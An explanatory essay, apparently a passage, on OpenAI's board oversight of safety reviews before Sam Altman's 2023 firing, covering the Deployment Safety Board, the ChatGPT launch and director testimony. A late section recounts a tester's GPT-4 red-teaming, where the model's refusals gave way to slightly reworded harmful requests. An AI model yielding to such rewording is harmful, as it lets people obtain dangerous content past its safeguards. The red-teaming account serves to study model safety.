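# What OpenAI's board knew about safety processes before it fired Sam Altman in November 2023

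## The board, its powers and the safety reviews it relied on

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2022 it had outside investors, paying customers and a partnership with Microsoft, but the original nonprofit's board still controlled it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

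Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have since argued that the board could not do its job because it depended on Altman for information about the company. Toner says, for example, that he gave the directors inaccurate information about the safety reviews that new AI models had to pass before release. How serious that would be depends on the board's purpose and on what the reviews involved.

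### A nonprofit in control of a company

In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money, because training large AI models takes a great deal of computing power and a charity cannot sell shares to pay for it. OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stake. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all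 of humanity.

OpenAI's structure later gained more layers of companies, but the nonprofit stayed at the top. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a management company that controlled the for-profit side, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the capped-profit business underneath. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School notes.

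According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the firing, a majority of OpenAI's directors could add or remove directors, and the board determined whether and when OpenAI had attained AGI. No shareholder could vote the directors out. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the leaders of the old structure owed a duty to its charitable purpose, which state attorneys general could enforce. The article's claim that the board was answerable only to itself is therefore slightly overstated, although attorneys general do not supervise a charity from day to day.

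The directors of a nonprofit oversee the officers who run it. One of their most important responsibilities is to choose the chief executive, evaluate his work and dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the role this way to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company and its leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is a standard account of a nonprofit board's duties.

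McCauley, whose recorded testimony the jury saw the same day, said she had joined the board in November 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that could resist pressure from investors. Its weak point was that it relied on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed.

The 2019 announcement helps explain why that point was weak. OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time, and that only those without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. It announced no comparable rule about information, such as what management had to tell the board before a release, or when. This may not have looked like an omission at the time, when OpenAI had around 100 employees and said it would concentrate on developing new technologies, "not commercial products". Three years later it was releasing products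 to the public, but its board had been designed for a laboratory.

### The directors

When former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they can only mean the independent directors, those who were not OpenAI employees. The other directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, ran the company, and Brockman also chaired the board.

| Director | Position | November 2022 | November 2023 |
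|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Executive: chief executive | On the board | On the board |
| Greg Brockman | Executive: president, and chairman of the board | On the board | On the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Executive: chief scientist | On the board | On the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent: chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | On the board | On the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent: technology entrepreneur | On the board | On the board |
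| Helen Toner | Independent: AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | On the board | On the board |
| Reid Hoffman | Independent: investor and Microsoft director | On the board | Left in March 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Independent: executive at Musk's company Neuralink | On the board | Left in March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Independent: former US congressman | On the board | Left in July 2023 |

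Seven of the nine names in the 2022 column were already on the list OpenAI published in 2019. Toner and Hurd joined in 2021, the year another independent director, Holden Karnofsky, left. Zilis was on the board when ChatGPT came out, according to her own testimony. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that she recalled raising concerns about the launch as a director.

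In November 2022 the board had six independent directors and three executives, so the independent directors could outvote the executives. After the three departures of 2023, the board had three of each by that November. Removing a chief executive took a majority, four votes out of six, so the independent directors needed the vote of at least one of Altman's fellow executives.

Brockman and Sutskever were also both company insiders and board members, so they, like Altman, were in a position to tell the independent directors what was happening at OpenAI. This matters when assigning blame for what those directors did not hear. The former directors have mostly criticized Altman, which is understandable because reporting to the board is a chief executive's job. But the claim that Altman did not tell them something is separate from the claim that nobody did, and each needs its own evidence.

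### What a model had to pass before release

A formal safety process is a review with set steps that a model or feature must go through before release. Informal testing may be just as thorough, but a formal process lets a board check whether a model went through the review.

OpenAI's best-documented safety review process was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with Microsoft. Despite its name, the DSB was not part of the board of directors. The most useful description of it is in a Microsoft policy paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, released with the blog post *Progress with our AI commitments* (27 October 2023) three weeks before the firing. In the paper, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the DSB's processes in 2021 because they foresaw a need for a comprehensive review before release, well ahead of any law that required one.

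The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the DSB reviewed any model that reached one before its first release or "downstream deployment" (later use in other products). Teams prepared detailed documents for the review on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The documents drew, "as appropriate", on red teaming (trying to make a model behave harmfully before the public can) and on outside evaluations. The DSB's review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the model as it would appear in a Microsoft product. Microsoft wrote that several advanced models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint review by October 2023.

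Microsoft, one of the DSB's two owners, wrote this account for governments. It describes how the DSB was designed and is thin evidence of how it behaved in practice. The account also omits who sat on the DSB, how many members each company had, how they reached a decision, and the thresholds for review. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the DSB had to review a chat interface on top of an existing model, or an upgraded version of a model that had already passed. OpenAI released a product of each kind between November 2022 and November 2023.

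It is unclear whether the DSB could block a release. The best evidence comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. According to the report, the DSB's task was to review new models for major risks before their public release, and Kokotajlo treated its approval as something Microsoft should have obtained before a test in 2022. So at least one person inside the company understood the review as a required step. But a rule that a release needs approval is weaker than a power to stop it, and neither Kokotajlo nor Microsoft explained what would happen if the DSB refused or who could overrule it.

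Kokotajlo's impression was that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That might mean the reviews were weak, or that most models were in good order by the time they were reviewed. Kokotajlo puts the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, and someone with that estimate will want reviews to stop more models than most people would.

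Microsoft's account of the DSB process includes no step at which OpenAI's board learns the result of a review, which is the most important gap for the directors. The rules OpenAI adopted in December 2023, a month after the firing, did include such a step. According to The Edge Singapore, a "preparedness" team would report every month to an internal safety advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board, and the board could reverse management's decision on whether to release a system. If the DSB reported to the directors in 2022 and 2023, nobody has said so publicly. Without such reports, an independent director who wanted to know whether a model had passed would have had to ask management and trust the answer.

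OpenAI was still developing other formal processes when the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft's paper describes OpenAI's general policy on risk, the Risk-Informed Development Policy, as "in-progress", and OpenAI had announced the preparedness team only that October.

### The firing and what the former directors have said since

In a brief statement on 17 November 2023, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) and nearly every other account of the affair repeat the quoted phrase. The directors gave no example and did not mention safety. Sutskever had voted with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, giving them the four votes needed to fire Altman.

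Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft objected. Altman returned as chief executive after four days, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. In her parting message, quoted by Robison (2023), Toner wished "Adam, Bret, and Larry all the best" but left out Altman.

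Toner and McCauley said little in public for six months. On 26 May 2024 they published an article in The Economist, in which they mainly argued for regulation. They wrote that OpenAI had been the best candidate for a company that could govern itself, but their experience had persuaded them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They also wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. This linked the firing to safety reviews, but they still described no incident that a reader could check.

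Toner gave examples in an interview released two days later, on 28 May, by a podcast called The TED AI Show. She had recorded it some weeks before the article appeared, and because she co-wrote the article, the two are not independent sources. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

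The South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reports her claim that on multiple occasions Altman gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

These two claims need different proof. To show that the information was inaccurate, one needs to know what Altman told the directors in particular conversations and what had really happened. A charge of dishonesty would also require evidence of what he knew at the time. Toner did not name a model, a date or a process in the interview.

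Whether the board could judge how well the safety processes worked is a separate question from whether management gave it a false report. The directors would have been just as ignorant if management had told them nothing. A false report would have done limited harm if they had a second source, such as the DSB's own paperwork or a frank conversation with another executive. Toner's answer on this point was that the chief executive is a board's "main conduit to the company". That still leaves other conduits, and it is fair to ask the independent directors how hard they tried to use them.

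She also conceded in the interview that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any one incident, but said that the accumulation over years convinced the four directors that they could not believe him. Finding each incident excusable on its own therefore does not necessarily answer her argument. But an accumulation of excusable incidents is damning only if at least some of the excuses were false.

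OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment, though Taylor and Summers published a reply in The Economist that same week.

Toner and McCauley made these claims most recently, and most formally, in depositions, which are sworn testimony given before trial. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched video of Toner's deposition on Wednesday 6 May 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported, and of McCauley's the next day. This is better evidence than a podcast because they testified under oath and risked perjury, but it is still partial because jurors saw only selected segments.

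McCauley told the lawyers that the board had had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She grouped the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report on the trial, also reports her concern that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual structure to work. Toner also described a pattern rather than a single decisive act. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes the former directors' description of the pattern as behaviour "related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

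Toner's deposition also touched on the safety reviews themselves. Robertson and colleagues report her saying that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so that no clear-cut test of safety exists, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The second comment fits a little awkwardly with what she had told the podcast, because it suggests she had some view of how the reviews worked, unless she formed that view after she left. "Basically impossible" may have been too strong. Her evidence better supports a narrower complaint, that the directors saw something of the reviews but could not rely on what Altman told them about any particular one.

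## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and Toner says that nobody had told the board it was coming. In this, the best known of her examples, she complains that Altman did not mention the launch, whereas she says he described the safety reviews wrongly. The facts about the launch are easier to establish because nobody has to reconstruct a private conversation, but there is more room for argument about whether he should have mentioned it.

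### From shelved project to public release

According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, "Altman and company" shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. Those tools failed to catch on inside OpenAI. Meanwhile, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and other image generators had set off a rush of interest in AI, and in November OpenAI decided to release the chatbot after all. The quoted passage links Altman to the decision to shelve ChatGPT but doesn't say who at OpenAI decided to revive it.

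If this account is right, there was no launch to report at the end of October, and Altman had at most a few weeks to tell the directors before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. He would therefore not have kept the launch secret from them for long. There may have been no board meeting in that time, but that does not explain why he didn't email them.

OpenAI presented the release modestly. On launch day Altman posted a link on Twitter and invited people to talk to the chatbot, which he called "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release". The South China Morning Post recalled that the company had described ChatGPT as an AI model that "interacts in a conversational way". A million users signed up in five days.

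ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which programmers could already use through OpenAI's API, a service that lets software send text to a model and receive its reply. For ChatGPT, OpenAI adapted the model for conversation and put it on a web page that people could use without programming.

Much less is known about the safety review. Microsoft's account of the Deployment Safety Board does not make clear whether ChatGPT or the model beneath it went through a joint review. OpenAI's staff may have tested the chatbot carefully without any formal process. The directors' complaint, as reporters have relayed it, is about the board's lack of notice of the launch. Neither Toner nor Zilis is reported to have said that OpenAI released ChatGPT without a review it should have had, so the launch is poor evidence that OpenAI evaded its safety procedures.

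### Whether anyone had to tell the board

OpenAI's founders once planned to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Altman told Musk in an email on 20 November 2015, which OpenAI later published, that the bylaws would include this requirement and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to it.

The email shows only that Altman had such a rule in mind before OpenAI existed. Even if the founders adopted it word for word, it would hardly have covered ChatGPT, because few people in 2022 would have called a chatbot built on a months-old model a potential threat to humanity, and the people best placed to judge that worked for Altman. The rule also looks weaker because Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders, which would have given the founders three of the five votes on their own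 releases. By November 2022, six of the nine directors were independent, so the same rule would have been a stronger check on management, at least for releases that management recognised as dangerous.

Whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review ChatGPT depends on its unpublished thresholds. If GPT-3.5 was capable enough to need a joint review, a public chatbot built on it could reasonably count as a later use of the model and need one too. Otherwise, ChatGPT probably needed no review, unless the companies treated the conversational version as a new model. Microsoft described no requirement to tell the directors in either case.

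So Altman broke no documented rule by staying silent, but he had told the board about at least one other release he wanted. On 1 October 2022 he emailed the directors about OpenAI's strategy on open-source models. The email, which came out through *Musk v. Altman* and which Willison reproduces, said he wanted to build and release, soon, a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He promised more discussion at the next board meeting. He wrote that he wanted to move before Stability or someone else did, and that he thought the release would discourage others from putting out similarly powerful models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money.

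This email weakens the argument that ChatGPT was too minor to mention. Two months before the launch, Altman had thought the release of a model at the level of GPT-3, which was older and weaker than the one behind ChatGPT, was worth the board's attention. The competitor he named made Stable Diffusion, one of the tools whose success, according to Forbes, helped persuade OpenAI to revive the chatbot.

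Altman had a better reason to consult the board about giving a model away than about launching ChatGPT, because a company can take down a website but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. He also described the open-source plan as part of "extensive discussions" that were already going on. The email therefore does not prove that he recognised a duty to report every release, but it shows that he knew how to tell the directors about one and sometimes did so early enough for them to object.

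### What the directors have testified

Toner said in her podcast interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In her deposition, as reported by Robertson and colleagues, she said that she herself found out by seeing screenshots there. This makes the lapse look slightly worse, because screenshots of people's conversations with the chatbot would have begun to circulate only once the public was using it. It seems that nobody had told her on the day of the launch either.

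She also testified that she was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She said the episode led her to believe that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She was inferring his attitude and did not claim to have heard him express it. Her charge is also milder than deceit, since a chief executive may not inform his directors because he considers them unimportant, without meaning to mislead them.

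Shivon Zilis testified in person on the day the jury watched Toner's deposition. She said that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. Robertson and colleagues report that she was complaining about the lack of advance notice. That fits Toner's account and makes more sense than the timing in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), which places her remarks in the period when the company was preparing the release and might suggest that the board knew about the launch and objected beforehand.

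Zilis was not a neutral witness. She has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink, and his lawyers represented her. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that before Zilis joined the board in 2020, she asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI's founders to keep information flowing to him, and that he said yes. Zilis testified that once she was a director she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, repeatedly confronted her about answers that differed from her deposition and mocked her for recovering her "long-lost memories".

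Still, Zilis is fairly credible on this point. Toner had given the same account two years earlier, and the two women were not obvious allies. Zilis had left the board eight months before the firing, and she sent Altman a sympathetic text afterward saying she had no idea what was going on. In Wang's account, the main points of Eddy's cross-examination included promises made to Musk, Musk's plans for an AI laboratory at Tesla, and Zilis's vote for a 2023 deal with Microsoft, but not the launch of ChatGPT. A news summary can leave things out, but a lawyer who could show that the board had been told would have had good reason to do so.

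It is unclear how strongly the board reacted. Zilis remembered extreme concern from the entire board, while Toner remembered being unsurprised. Both could be true, since people can be concerned about something they half expected. But "entire board" cannot be literally true, because it would include Altman. Zilis was also speaking more than three years later, and knowing what ChatGPT had become may have affected her memory.

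Tasha McCauley's testimony, as reported, supports Toner in general terms but adds no separate recollection. In its account of that testimony, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the launch among the matters on which Altman kept the board uninformed. However, it says this in the reporter's words and does not quote McCauley on how or when she heard of ChatGPT. The evidence about the other three independent directors at the time, D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd, is largely Toner's use of "we" and Zilis's reference to the "entire board".

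Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chairman of its board, also knew about the chatbot. He told Forbes that before the release "none of us were that enamored by it", which implies that he had tried it or at least discussed it with people who had. It is very hard to believe that he then missed the decision to launch. As chairman, he was at least as responsible as Altman for telling the other directors. The board's independent members learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, but Altman and Brockman almost certainly knew beforehand.

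Sutskever probably knew as well, because he was chief scientist and this was a public release of the company's research, but he is not reported to have testified that he did. If he knew, he too did not tell the independent directors. A year later, he joined them in dismissing Altman for a lack of candour.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's first response to the podcast was a general expression of disappointment from Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board. Taylor and Larry Summers addressed the ChatGPT launch in a reply published in The Economist on 30 May 2024. In a passage quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), they wrote that, although this was "perhaps difficult to remember now", OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. They added that it was built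 on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months.

They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in the previous six months. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they agreed AI needs effective regulation.

Nothing in the passage about ChatGPT contradicts Toner. Taylor and Summers explained why the launch had seemed unimportant, which would be an odd response if someone had told the board about it. They both joined after the firing, so they could not have denied her account from their own knowledge. Their praise of Altman's openness likewise rests on their own experience of him in 2024, so it is not evidence about 2022. Altman might well have taken more care with his new directors after losing and regaining his job.

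Much of the defence is factually sound, though. Altman called ChatGPT a research release on the day it came out, so his colleagues did not invent the description later to excuse him. OpenAI's staff also seem to have been surprised by its popularity. Sandhini Agarwal told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that the number of people using it was "definitely a surprise for all of us". John Schulman had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but not such mainstream popularity. They and Brockman gave these accounts more than a year before Toner's interview, when nobody was publicly accusing Altman of hiding the launch, so they had no reason to play down their expectations on his behalf.

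Describing ChatGPT as a "research project" was incomplete but not false. According to Forbes, OpenAI revived the chatbot partly in response to other companies' tools, so it was competing as well as learning. Altman also wrote in his launch-day thread that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think". He thought he was showing the public an early version of something important, though he did not predict a hit.

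Critics have most directly attacked the claim about the existing model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, pointed out that the earlier version of GPT-3.5 was a back-end tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was a consumer product with features such as word-by-word typing, which in his view gave a false impression of humanness. He concluded that the board should have known it was being developed. Marcus is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but his distinction is fair, and people with no stake in the dispute had drawn it before him. A speaker at a Brookings (2023) event in March 2023 distinguished the form of these systems from their substance, and said that ChatGPT had "really wowed people because of its form".

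Eight months of use by programmers gave real reassurance about what the model could do, because some of its faults would have shown up in that time. It was much less informative about how people would respond to a machine that conversed with them, or what very large numbers of untrained users would do with it. The Deployment Safety Board's review was triggered by the capability of the model, so it could easily miss a change in who used the model and how.

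### Concealment, neglect or a missing rule

There is a reasonable case that a board need not hear about a launch that management considers minor. Directors are part-time and companies release many things, so a board that is notified of everything will soon stop reading the notices. Advance warning would probably not have changed the release of ChatGPT either. The directors would have heard that OpenAI was releasing a conversational demo built on a model already in use, and most boards would have let it go ahead.

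Nobody foresaw ChatGPT's success, but that is a poor reason for not telling the directors. If they hear only about the launches that management expects to matter, their oversight depends on management's forecasts, and this forecast was badly wrong. Notice should depend on something people can observe before a release, such as whether the public will be able to use a kind of system that previously only programmers could. ChatGPT would have met that test whatever anyone at OpenAI thought of its prospects. Notice also takes much less work than approval. A paragraph like the one Altman sent in October would have been enough, and it would have let the directors ask what review the chatbot had been through.

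Altman should have notified the board before the launch, but his failure to do so does not prove that he was hiding it. He announced ChatGPT publicly himself, though he could still have deliberately kept the directors uninformed until it was too late for them to object. Showing that he did would require a message in which he chose not to tell them, or a false answer to a director who had asked. Toner and Zilis are not reported to have described either. Neglect is more likely, because ChatGPT was revived at short notice and its own makers thought little of it. Neglect is also enough to support Toner's inference that Altman did not put much effort into keeping the board informed.

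The independent directors bear some of the responsibility. Toner's remark that she was used to being uninformed supports her claim of a pattern, but it also means she had recognised the problem before ChatGPT came out. She and the other independent directors held six of the nine votes, so they could have instructed management to tell them about every public release. If Zilis is right that they complained strongly after the launch, Altman must have known from then on that they expected to hear about launches, and ignorance of their wishes would be a much weaker excuse the next time.

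## An outside tester's warning to a director about GPT-4

In about October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, an outside tester named Nathan Labenz warned one of OpenAI's directors that the company did not have GPT-4, its next and much stronger model, under control. He told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from the week of the firing, and answered the title's question with "I don't think so". He told it at greater length in a podcast released on 22 November 2023, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him soon afterwards, published a transcript.

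Labenz was not part of OpenAI's management or of the group that dismissed Altman. His story is also unusual because it shows how a director handled a safety warning that had not come through the chief executive.

### From customer to tester

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI and was an early OpenAI customer. In August 2022 OpenAI invited Waymark by email to try the model it later named GPT-4. Labenz used it that night and thought it far better than anything the public had seen. An OpenAI employee then interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model might be useful for knowledge work. He replied that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. It seemed to him that the company did not know what it had made, so he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. OpenAI added him to its red team of outside testers.

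He dropped his other work and, by his own account, tested the model for 80 hours a week for two months, unpaid. OpenAI had trained the first version he tested to do whatever a user asked and had not yet trained it to refuse anything. It complied with every kind of harmful request he tried, including requests about violence. He found this chilling, but staff assured him they would not release the model in that state.

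A later version worried Labenz more. OpenAI told the testers to expect this "safety" edition to refuse all prohibited content. It refused a dangerous request when the request was worded most bluntly, but complied after a trivial change of wording. When Labenz reported this, OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce it, and he sent them screenshots.

Labenz also had a low opinion of the testing programme. By his count it had about 30 participants. Half were engaged, and most had little skill at prompting (wording requests to bring out what a model can do). One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, and Labenz was sure that person had used GPT-4 incorrectly. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance and told them not to run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Labenz asked whether the company had set conditions for releasing GPT-4, and what it would do if later models could not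 be controlled. Staff told him there was a plan but they couldn't share it.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4, because the model was too weak to do catastrophic harm even without controls. But he warned that the company seemed to be improving its models much faster than its means of controlling them, and that if this continued, GPT-4's successor might be too dangerous to release.

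### What the director knew

Labenz told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone above them. They neither encouraged nor forbade this. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours about GPT-4. The friends advised him not to go outside the organisation and put him in touch with a board member.

Labenz expected the director to know GPT-4 roughly as well as he did. The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had never used it. Labenz remembers the director saying they were "confident I could get access to it if I wanted to". Labenz urged the director to try it, offered his reports, and asked for an inquiry into the gap between what the model could do and how well OpenAI could control it. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

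Not long afterwards, the team that ran the programme removed him from it in a video meeting because he had been talking to people about the model. He later worked out that another tester had reported him, apparently out of fear that news of such a powerful system would speed up the race between AI companies. After the removal, the director wrote to him, saying that the director had learned from the team that he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would pursue the matter internally. The director also gave him some assurance about continuing to press for safety, and they had no further contact.

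Labenz has not named the director. He once writes "her", which would narrow the possibilities to McCauley, Toner and Zilis. When he interviewed Toner in 2025, he said they had last spoken while he was on the GPT-4 red team and she was on the board, according to the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. That makes her a plausible candidate, but neither of them said this was the conversation he had described, and he may have known more than one director. Toner answered only his next question, about OpenAI's contradictory public messages. No director appears to have confirmed or disputed his account.

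### OpenAI's version of the same testing

OpenAI described its preparations in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks that it published with the release in March 2023. It had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and had engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. They tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI added safeguards between rounds. The company also ran its own automated tests. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

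Labenz left months before the testing ended, so the figures of 30 testers and more than 50 can both be right. He and OpenAI also largely agree about the model. OpenAI conceded that the early version could produce hate speech and content useful for planning attacks, and that even at launch its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases." But it also reported that the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content, progress that Labenz could not have seen from the red team.

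Labenz and OpenAI differ on how good the testing was. OpenAI called it very useful, though not comprehensive, and admitted that its choice of testers favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It did not report how many hours the testers had worked, how well they could use the model, or what standard GPT-4 had to meet. In a footnote, OpenAI said it left the raw model, before any fine-tuning, out of its comparison because the experts had found it hard to use effectively, which hints that Labenz was right about their skills.

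Other testers had a higher opinion of the exercise. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, interviewed more than a dozen testers for the Financial Times, including Labenz, and many called the assessment rigorous. Several who tested for security risks said the model's answers had become considerably safer over the months. She reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work and that most were paid about $100 an hour.

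Those figures partly explain Labenz's complaint about low engagement. He worked 80 hours a week for two months, nearly 700 hours in all, so people who had agreed to give a few days were bound to seem disengaged by comparison. But the figures also lend his complaint some support. Fifty people working 10 to 40 hours each would have put in between 500 and 2,000 hours, so if both sets of figures are roughly right, one unpaid volunteer, whom OpenAI had not planned on, did at least a quarter of the red team's work.

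Another GPT-4 tester, Harvard researcher Aviv Ovadya, also said that this kind of testing had to go further, in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*. OpenAI was new to external red teaming, which it began for major releases only in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Labenz says staff later told him they had learned a lot from GPT-4 and would do some things differently.

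### How far to believe him

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Labenz publicly. The closest thing to an insider's reply came in 2025 from Steven Adler, who had led the early work on deploying GPT-4. By then he had left the company and joined a court brief arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of it, so he was not speaking for management. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he agreed that the model's early refusals had been "very brittle". He also said OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with a weaker model because it did not consider GPT-4 ready. This suggests the company knew it had more work to do on safety, regardless of what its staff told testers. Adler did not discuss the director or Labenz's removal.

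Labenz is a good witness to what he saw himself. OpenAI featured his company on its website, and he kept quiet for a year partly because he did not want to damage the relationship. He says plenty in OpenAI's favour and blames the director as well as management. He had described the red team on his podcast before the firing, so he did not invent his worries about the model to fit it.

The evidence for the conversation with the director is weaker. The tester made it public only when the industry was trying to work out what "not consistently candid" meant, and he offered it as a clue. He admits that he has replayed the memory so often that it may be "a corrupted image a little bit". The strongest detail is the word "indiscretions", which he says is exact and came in a written message, but he has not published the message. He did not hear what the team told the director. His essay says the team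 called him untrustworthy, but he probably inferred that from the director's note.

Labenz also changed his mind about OpenAI. When ChatGPT appeared, he tried his old test requests on it, and its refusals were far stronger than those of the safety edition. He later learned that Microsoft had whole teams studying GPT-4, and concluded that he had seen only a narrow part of the work and that OpenAI had not been negligent. But he still had some criticisms. One harmful use he had reported, a kind of online fraud, kept working in every version he tried until November 2023, when a new version refused the most blatant form of the request but not a subtler one.

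Labenz's story is poor evidence against Altman, who does not appear in it. The staff running the red team removed Labenz and spoke to the director. Labenz reasons that Altman cannot have impressed the importance of GPT-4 on the board, or this director would have tried it. That may be right, but it is a guess about conversations he was not part of. Nobody had hidden the model from the director, who knew it existed, had watched it work and expected to get access on request. Labenz writes that a director who doesn't bother to try GPT-4 has only herself to blame. He thinks his warning at most "planted a seed" for the firing a year later.

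### Asking management about a warning

Toner has said that a board learns about its company mainly through the chief executive, but this director also heard from Labenz. By then he had perhaps used GPT-4 more than anyone else, and he didn't work for OpenAI, so he wasn't risking his job by speaking up. The director took his warning to management, who said Labenz was indiscreet, and the director stopped talking to him.

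The team that supplied this judgement ran the programme Labenz was criticising and had just removed him from it. Its complaint about him was fair, because he had described an unreleased model to friends outside the company. OpenAI also had reasons for secrecy beyond business. It worried about setting off a race, and the forecasters it consulted predicted that a quieter launch would reduce the danger. But his indiscretion didn't mean he was wrong about the model. The director's note, as Labenz relays it, didn't address whether the safety edition worked or whether OpenAI had set conditions for release.

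The director could have settled much of this without trusting either side. In an afternoon, the director could have tried a few of the requests in Labenz's reports on the model to see whether its refusals held up. The director could also have asked management in writing about the release conditions and shared the answer with the other independent directors. Other options were to ask other testers what they had found, or to ask the Deployment Safety Board, which Labenz never mentions.

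The director could have asked management for its side without giving up Labenz as a source. Without him, the director had nobody outside the company to say whether management's answers were true, and Labenz no longer had the access he would have needed to find out. The director did have some reason to act this way. A board member can hardly act on an outsider's word without hearing the company's side, and it would have been awkward to keep discussing a secret model with someone who had already talked about it. The director may also have pressed management hard afterwards. Labenz would not have known, because nobody was telling him anything by then.

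## GPT-4 approvals and the unapproved test in India

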